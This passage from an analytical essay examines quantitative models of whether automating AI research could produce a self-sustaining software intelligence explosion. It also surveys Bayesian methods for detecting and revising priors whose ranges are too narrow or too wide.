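Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks. Each has its own returns, and self-sustaining acceleration requires both to exceed 1:

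efficiency returns = efficiency growth ÷ research staff growth

capability returns = k × s × time-horizon growth ÷ ((1 − σ) × research staff growth)

The share of time-horizon growth due to software is s, with growth measured on a logarithmic scale. The parameter σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, and the index k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. When k is 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that still needed people before the doubling.

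| Input | Baseline | Range | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 to 7.5 | Four estimates with chosen weights |
| Research staff growth | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9 to 3.2 | Staff counts; upper end adds compute for experiments, lower end mirrors it |
| Time-horizon growth | 6.9-fold a year | 4.8 to 10.6 | METR's interval for the period since 2023 |
| Software share, s | 46% | 31% to 71% | A published interval for algorithmic progress |
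| Task-length index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | A different cut-off and a different dataset |
| Substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Mainly other economic models |

Only the ranges for time-horizon growth and the software share come fully from statistical intervals. Tadepalli notes that no estimate of σ exists. The baseline for k comes from 15 tasks longer than four hours, and lowering the cut-off to one hour reduces the baseline from 1.31 to 0.52.

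The baseline returns are 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold of 1, and 3.45 for capability. Progress keeps accelerating only in the 49% of simulated draws where both exceed 1. Only capability returns exceed 1 in 37% of draws, only efficiency returns do in 7%, and neither does in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws, a result Tadepalli considers more robust than the 49%.

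The wide range for σ therefore matters less than it seems. Tadepalli excludes values of 1 or more, at which AI labour could fully make up for scarce human labour. Including them could raise the 49% to at most 56%, the share of draws in which the efficiency returns exceed 1.

The weights used to estimate the efficiency growth rate matter far more. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on falling prices for running AI models, which implies 3.2-fold growth a year. Three estimates of training efficiency share the other half equally. Two of these imply about 2.5-fold and 2.7-fold growth. The third, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of compute, implies 1.09-fold growth.

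| Weights | Baseline efficiency returns | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all four | 0.92 | about 40% |
| Tadepalli's weights | 1.07 | 56% |
| Lowest estimate left out | 1.26 | about 70% |

The first and last rows are recalculations with Tadepalli's formula. The resulting prior also practically excludes the lowest estimate, which is almost six standard deviations below the prior's centre on a logarithmic scale. Sampling from the four estimates separately would leave the share of draws above 1 almost unchanged, at about 57%, but put a sixth of them near 0.1, where software progress would quickly fade. That possibility deserves some weight because past gains that depended on growing compute may not continue when compute is fixed.

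The model sets no limit on software progress, so the 49% is the share of draws in which acceleration would never stop. Any finite limit would reduce that share to zero. The result is better read as a test of whether acceleration could start, not of how far software would improve.

### Returns estimated from sparse data

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research. Two of the three estimates have 90% intervals that include values below 1, and the widest interval runs from 0.38 to 2.7, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published in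 each field, so their estimates depend on how they defined each field.

Chan and colleagues explain why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly during the period the estimates cover, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low. These uncertainties justify a wide range for r, though the data don't support a factor of three in particular.

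Chan and colleagues also calculate that, at the average of these estimates, progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months if r stayed constant. If r instead fell steadily as software approached a limit, as in the Forethought model, progress would become ten times faster only with a limit about 16 orders of magnitude away, at the very top of Davidson and Houlden's range. Even a distant limit can change a forecast for the next two years if it lowers returns from the start.

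### Compute and time as bottlenecks

AI research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. Davidson and Houlden assume that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that 1 is the threshold below which fixed compute puts a ceiling on effective research, however many AI researchers there are. In that case, progress could accelerate indefinitely only if it could also do so with a constant number of human researchers.

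Davidson puts numbers on the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. In a standard formula with a parameter ρ of −0.2, an elasticity of 0.83, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. If labour and compute start with equal weight, the maximum is 2^(−1/ρ):

| ρ | Elasticity | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
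| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,000 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |

If ρ were −0.5, three quarters of Davidson and Houlden's prior for the initial speed-up would fall on impossible values. Fixing the elasticity at 1 is therefore a much stronger assumption than any of the ranges they sample.

The data are inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which would remove the bottleneck, and about zero when they counted only experiments near the scale of the largest models, which would make it severe.

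Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. That helps if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. If they need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, better algorithms don't help by themselves, because the largest runs also become more powerful. Davidson and Houlden have a better reply for the case where researchers need these near-frontier experiments. Software kept improving in the past even though growth in compute didn't increase the number of such experiments a company could run, since the largest training runs grew too.

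Training also takes time. In the run with an r of 2.1 and a high limit, software doubles in under three hours at its fastest, but training runs can currently take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed to complete one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and doubts that developers can shorten it indefinitely. If each generation took at least a week and doubled software once, at most 6.5 years of progress could occur in a year, regardless of the assumed limit.

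Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which companies use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, and the results barely changed. But in that version, training time can halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, with no minimum. The test therefore addresses the objection that retraining uses up some of the gains, but not Ord's objection that there is a shortest possible generation.

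### What could narrow the inputs

**Efficiency growth.** Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for all methods combined. Cunningham and colleagues attribute part of the uncertainty to poor estimates of how much compute was used to train models since 2024, a figure companies could supply. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the efficiency growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration can sustain itself, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

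**Returns to research effort.** Estimating r also requires knowing how fast research effort grows. Companies could report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. No public data exist on spending to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a test that can be used before full automation. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising.

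A high value in such a test might not last. AI may speed up the parts of research where results are easy to check, and some of those have limited room for improvement. For example, if low-level code uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double efficiency. Records of which algorithms are improving would help show whether a speed-up is broad or comes from parts that will soon reach their limits.

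Companies could publish how much they spend on experiments of each size, which would help show whether near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. To measure capability directly, Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each. It publishes only totals, so Tadepalli had to infer automation from time horizons.

**Initial speed-up.** Measurements of faster progress at companies such as Anthropic already bear on this input, though only for partly automated research.

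The distance to the limit is the hardest input to narrow. If returns decline steadily, a forecaster could in principle infer the limit from how fast r falls. But in the median run, r after ten doublings is 0.95 with the low limit and 1.11 with the high one, a difference much smaller than the error in any published estimate of r. If returns instead stay constant until software is near its limit, early measurements of r contain no information about the limit.

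Comparisons with human learning can at least raise the lower bound on the limit to software progress. An AI that matched a top researcher after about 10²⁴ FLOP of training would show that software can learn as efficiently as a person. The further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden expect would still be a guess.

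## How to test whether a range is too narrow

Most checks for a bad prior compare it with the data, so they can find a misplaced bound only if the data bear on it. Two earlier examples differ in this respect. In the first, a forecaster's prior is uniform over growth rates and allows doubling times of 5 to 9 months, but the true doubling time is 4 months. In the second, training compute has reached 10²⁷ FLOP and grows fivefold a year. The forecaster's prior on its ceiling is log-uniform from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ FLOP, but the true ceiling is 10³¹ FLOP.

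### Simulating data

A forecaster can test a prior before using any real data by drawing values from it and simulating the data each value would produce. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bayesian workflow* that people often find it easier to judge measurable outcomes than a model's parameters. Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017) say in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* that the simulations should include extreme but plausible data and nothing completely implausible.

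In the doubling-time example, a time horizon of 5 hours would grow to between 13 and 26 hours in a year. If a forecaster would be only mildly surprised by 40 hours, the range is too narrow. This test won't reveal a problem to a forecaster who considers 40 hours impossible.

Simulating only the next year is almost useless for testing the ceiling's range, because even a ceiling of 10²⁹ would barely slow growth by then. In ten-year simulations, compute always levels off at or below 10²⁹. The forecaster then has to judge, without data, whether that is plausible.

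A forecaster can also simulate data from the posterior and compare them with the data used to fit the model. Gabry and colleagues warn that this uses the data twice, and advise checking a feature that the model wasn't fitted to. In the doubling-time example, after two years, the last six measurements average 1.1 doublings above the fitted line, about 2.5 times the expected scatter. The ceiling example shows no such misfit.

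### Probability heaped at a bound

The simplest check after fitting is to see where the posterior lies within the range. The fastest tenth of the permitted growth rates (doubling times of 5 to 5.2 months) starts with 10% of the probability and has 24% after one year, 75% after two and 99% after three.

*Computational and statistical issues with uniform interval priors* explains that Stan converts a bounded quantity to an unbounded scale, on which the bound lies at infinity. Stan then needs large steps near the bound and small ones elsewhere, but it uses a single step size. This can make fitting slow or unstable, so either problem is a reason to check the bounds.

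Heaping doesn't prove that a bound is wrong, since the true value may lie close to a legitimate limit. A bound can also do harm without causing heaping. In the ceiling example, the posterior is flat on a logarithmic scale, and the top tenth of the range still has 10% of the probability.

### Moving the bound

According to Gelman and colleagues, the most direct way to learn how a prior affects a result is to refit the model with several priors. The next table shows the results of doing this for both examples, using two years of data for the doubling time.

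| Fastest doubling allowed | Median doubling time | Highest ceiling allowed | Median ceiling | Time to half the median ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.1 months | 10²⁹ | 10²⁸ | 1.4 years |
| 4 months | 4.2 months | 10³¹ | 10²⁹ | 2.9 years |
| 3 months | 4.0 months | 10³³ | 10³⁰ | 4.3 years |
| 2 months | 4.0 months | 10³⁵ | 10³¹ | 5.7 years |

Once the range is wide enough, the estimated doubling time stops changing at 4 months, so the data determine it. The ceiling estimate keeps changing however wide the range is, and each 100-fold increase in the upper bound delays the forecast slowdown by 1.4 years. Refitting with different bounds is the only check here that measures how much of the ceiling forecast comes from the bound, but it can't show which bound is right.

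Refitting can be slow for large models. Gelman and colleagues suggest reweighting the simulated values from the first fit instead, which works if the two posteriors are similar. But reweighting can't test a hard bound, because the first fit has no values beyond the bound.

A refit depends on the prior's shape as well as its limits. If the prior is uniform on the ceiling itself rather than on its logarithm, raising the upper bound from 10²⁹ to 10³¹ would put about 99% of the prior probability above the old bound.

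### Evans and Moshonov's test

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, turn the comparison between prior and data into a formal test. They summarise the data in a statistic that keeps all the information about the unknown quantity, then work out what the prior predicts for that statistic. The P-value is the probability, under the prior's prediction, of a result no more probable than the one observed.

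In one example, the prior for a success rate puts most of its probability below one half. Nine successes in ten trials give a P-value of 0.0001, which indicates a conflict between the prior and the data, while one success in ten gives 0.74. The software package *bayprior* (2026), which uses a related test, sets its default threshold at 0.05.

For the doubling time, the test statistic is the growth rate that best fits the data without any restriction. The P-value is 0.11 after one year, which is too high to reveal the problem. It falls to 0.0008 after two years, which is low enough to reveal it easily, and to about one in ten million after three.

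Evans and Moshonov assume that the model for the data is correct, so the forecaster should check that first. If the measurements scatter randomly around the best line fitted without the prior range, the conflict comes from the prior. If they form a pattern, such as a bend where the pace changed, the problem is the assumption of constant growth.

A conflict between the prior and the data doesn't always matter. Suppose the forecaster uses the normal prior from the earlier example, with 90% of its probability between the same limits. As data accumulate, the P-value levels off at 0.0005, but after four years the median doubling time is already 4.1 months. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the posterior with one from a noninformative prior, and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter in practice. They also recommend collecting more data, which eventually removes the prior's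 influence unless the prior rules out the true value.

The test doesn't reveal a problem with the ceiling, because the prior also predicts steady growth so far. It also can't detect a prior that is too wide. For a uniform prior from −w to w, the P-value approaches 1 as w increases, whatever the data.

### Power-scaling

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a check that doesn't require refitting the model. The check raises the prior to a power slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens it, and estimates how the posterior would change. It then does the same with the likelihood.

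| Posterior reacts to the prior | Posterior reacts to the likelihood | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data dominate |
| Yes | Yes | The prior and the data conflict |
| Yes | Little or not at all | The data are weak relative to the prior |

In one of their case studies, a model predicts body fat from 13 measurements, using the same prior for each coefficient. The check found a conflict between the prior and the data for wrist circumference, which varies much less than the other measurements and so needed a coefficient larger in magnitude. Rescaling the priors changed that coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86.

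The check works well for the soft version of the doubling-time range. After two years, the normal prior gives a median doubling time of 4.6 months. Squaring the prior raises the median to 5.0 months, and taking the prior's square root lowers it to 4.3. The same changes to the likelihood have the opposite effects, which is the sign that the prior and the data conflict.

The power-scaling check fails with the hard uniform range because a constant density stays constant when raised to any power, and zero stays zero. The posterior changes only when the likelihood is scaled, so the data appear to dominate even though the bound is holding the estimate at 5 months. Kallioinen and colleagues state that power-scaling doesn't affect flat priors, but a forecaster who runs the check automatically could easily miss this.

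With the log-uniform ceiling, neither change has any effect. A lognormal prior would be more revealing, because changing the prior would shift the posterior but changing the likelihood would hardly affect it. Kallioinen and colleagues describe a similar case in which a researcher expects an event in about one in 1,000 people and finds none in 100. The data are compatible with the prior but contain little information about the rate. The check makes only small changes, so it also can't show what would happen under a very different prior.

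### Comparing the posterior with the prior

Another quick check is to compare the spread of the posterior with that of the prior for each unknown quantity. If the data are informative, the posterior should be narrower.

After two years, the standard deviation of the growth rate has fallen by 77%. A drop like this can occur whether or not the estimate is right, so it helps to compare the posterior with the precision of the data as well. The posterior's standard deviation is 0.006 doublings a month, less than a third of the 0.020 that the data alone would give. A normal prior as wide as the original range would have left it at 0.016, so the extra precision comes from the bound.

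Nott, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences*, turn the comparison into a test by measuring how far the posterior has moved from the prior and calculating the probability, under the prior, of a change at least that large. In the doubling-time example, the change grows as the estimate gets farther from the middle of the range, so this test gives the same P-values as Evans and Moshonov's.

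The ceiling's posterior is identical to its prior, which correctly shows that the data contain no information about ceilings within the range. This result depends on where the range starts. If the prior had started at 10²⁵, growth to 10²⁷ would have made the posterior half as wide as the prior on a logarithmic scale. The forecaster might take this as progress towards finding the ceiling, when the data had only ruled out levels already passed.

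### Scoring later forecasts

Forecasters can also compare how well different priors predict data left out of the fit. Kallioinen and colleagues left out one observation at a time to compare two priors on how much of the variation in crime rates a model explains. The prior that their check had flagged predicted less well, scoring −326.7 against −318.9 for a less restrictive prior. For a growth forecast, a better test is to leave out the latest data, as Epoch AI does in its expanding-window validation.

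Suppose a second forecaster spreads probability evenly over all growth rates from zero to one doubling every 2 months. The first year's measurements are about equally probable under this wide range and the narrow one. After both forecasters update on them, the second year's measurements are 31 times as probable under the wide range, and the third year's are about 2,500 times as probable. Scoring the forecasts therefore shows that the range is too narrow, but only after the forecaster has relied on it for a year or two.

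To test the range for the ceiling, we can compare the upper bound of 10²⁹ with one of 10³⁵, assuming that the data rule out only the levels growth has passed. One more year of growth is 1.4 times as probable under the wider range, and two more years are 2.7 times as probable, because the narrow range gives more probability to an immediate slowdown. Such growth would be weak evidence for the wider range, and it wouldn't indicate how high the ceiling is.

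### Soft tails and justified hard bounds

Stan's advice against uniform priors also applies to other hard limits that have no logical or physical basis. Stan's *Strict or nonsensical parameter bounds* describes a warning for any quantity with both a lower and an upper bound, except for bounds of 0 and 1 or −1 and 1, which often have a logical basis. For an elasticity expected to be between 0 and 1, Stan's manual suggests a normal prior whose mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which leaves a 16% chance on each side of that range. *Interval constraints affect posterior means* replaces a uniform prior from 0 to 10 with an exponential prior with the same mean, which gives values above 10 a 14% chance.

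*Some containment prior models* describes how to set a soft prior by choosing two thresholds and a small probability beyond each. The choice of thresholds matters more than the softness. A normal prior on the growth rate with 1% beyond each end of the 5-to-9-month range puts the probability of a doubling time of 4 months or less at one in 2.6 million. A lognormal prior with 1% below 2 months and 1% above 24 months puts it at 15%. Forecasters should therefore choose thresholds that would shock them, not merely surprise them.

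Some hard bounds are worth keeping. The share of research tasks that AI can do can't exceed 100%, and a developer can't spend more on a training run in one year than the world produces. Cotra's spending cap of 1% of GDP is not a hard limit of this kind.

A hard bound can also provide information that the data lack. In the discussion under *Computational and statistical issues with uniform interval priors*, the statistician Thomas Lumley gives the example of tracing air pollution to its sources from the chemicals in it. Neither a source's contribution nor its chemical content can be negative, and the model can separate the sources only because of these bounds. Replacing them with soft bounds would discard that information.

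### Reserves and mixtures

Even a soft prior covers only the models that the forecaster has thought of. One remedy is to reserve some probability for "none of these models", as Cotra did with 10% in 2020. This catch-all makes no predictions, so the forecaster has to assign it some before Bayes' rule can update it. Lecture notes from CBMS-MUM (2012) argue that someone with no alternative to a model can't reject it, and that data incompatible with the model are a reason to start looking for an alternative.

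The forecaster could give the catch-all a vague prediction. In the doubling-time example, suppose that after three years the catch-all has a 5% probability and predicts that the measurement at month 48 is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 24 doublings. The narrow model predicts about 9.5, and the result is 12. The catch-all's probability rises only to 11% because its prediction covers such a wide range, so it is more useful for warning that the narrow model's range may be too narrow than for forecasting.

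If a forecaster puts 10% probability on ceilings above 10²⁹, continued growth raises that probability to 15% after one year and 27% after two, because it rules out lower ceilings. The forecaster still has to use judgment to divide that probability among the ceilings above 10²⁹.

A mixture of a narrow and a wide prior is usually more useful than a catch-all because both parts make definite predictions. However, the results depend on how wide the wide part is. In the earlier example, the wide part started with 1% of the probability and had 25% after two years. If it had covered a range of growth rates ten times as large, it would have had only 3%, because less of its probability would have been near the true rate. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes this dependence on the prior as almost unavoidable when comparing Bayesian models, and recalculates the models' probabilities under several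 settings to show how large it is.

Forecasters can also prepare a series of wider priors in advance and move to the next one if a test shows that the data conflict with the current one. This limits their freedom to choose a new prior for the answer it gives. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) discusses such a hierarchy of priors.

### What width costs

A very wide prior can favour extreme forecasts. If a forecaster spreads probability evenly over growth rates up to one doubling a month, then before any data are included, the median forecast is that a 5-hour time horizon will reach 320 hours in a year, with a 10% chance that it will exceed 8,900 hours, or more than four working years. Stan's developers warn that very diffuse priors pull results towards extreme values and conflict with basic knowledge about what is possible. Gabry and colleagues found the same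 problem in a model of air pollution, where supposedly vague priors generated impossible concentrations.

A wider range also slows learning when data are scarce. If the true doubling time were 6 months, a year of measurements would give a 90% interval of 5.1 to 8.5 months under the narrow range and 4.0 to 12 months under the wide one. Those intervals imply 2.7- to 5.1-fold growth over the next year under the narrow range and 2- to 8-fold growth under the wide one. A forecaster with good reasons for the narrow range would lose useful precision by switching to the wide one.

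Tests for conflict between the prior and the data can't reveal the problems caused by a range that is too wide. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) notes that a diffuse prior can avoid any such conflict and still bias the analysis. Simulating outcomes from the prior is a better check for excessive width.

### Revising a prior after seeing the data

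Statisticians disagree about whether it is legitimate to widen the range and rerun the model after a check fails. *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* (Mayo, 2015) collects their arguments.

Stephen Senn argues against changing a prior after seeing the data. A prior is supposed to represent what someone believed beforehand, so if some possible result would make them change it, it was wrong from the start, even if that result never occurs. For example, the forecaster who uses the narrow range gets an interval of 5.1 to 8.5 months. If they would have widened the range had the data reached its edge, they never fully believed in it, and the interval is too narrow.

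Andrew Gelman sees a model as a placeholder and the prior as one part of it. If the results don't make sense, the analyst must know something that the model leaves out, and should improve the model. Dennis Lindley also accepted changing a prior that led to an unacceptable posterior. One commenter gives the example of someone who carelessly chose a uniform prior from 0 to 100 when the data show overwhelmingly that the value is well above 100. Keeping that prior only for consistency would be hard to defend.

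David Cox sees nothing inherently inconsistent in such changes, but warns that people can make even very surprising effects seem plausible afterwards. A forecaster who dislikes an early date for transformative AI could keep adjusting the range until the forecast gave a later one. Kallioinen and colleagues therefore advise against tuning priors until the warnings disappear. They think a change is appropriate when a default prior turns out to be more restrictive than intended, but perhaps not when the prior expressed real knowledge.

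I. J. Good's method of imaginary results avoids some of the problem. Before looking at the data, the forecaster imagines possible results and chooses a prior they could accept after any of them. If they would widen the range after seeing 64-fold growth in two years, they should widen it now. Nobody can imagine every result, and Good accepted that people would sometimes have to change a prior after seeing the real results.

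Senn's objection supports choosing wider ranges in advance, but it doesn't justify keeping a bound that the data contradict. If the forecaster revises the range, they should publish the old forecast beside the new one, explain the change and test the new range only on later data. The third year's measurements would strongly test a doubling-time range widened after the second year. Compute won't pass 10²⁹, the old bound on the ceiling, for nearly three years, so any earlier revision of that bound has to rest on evidence about what limits compute.
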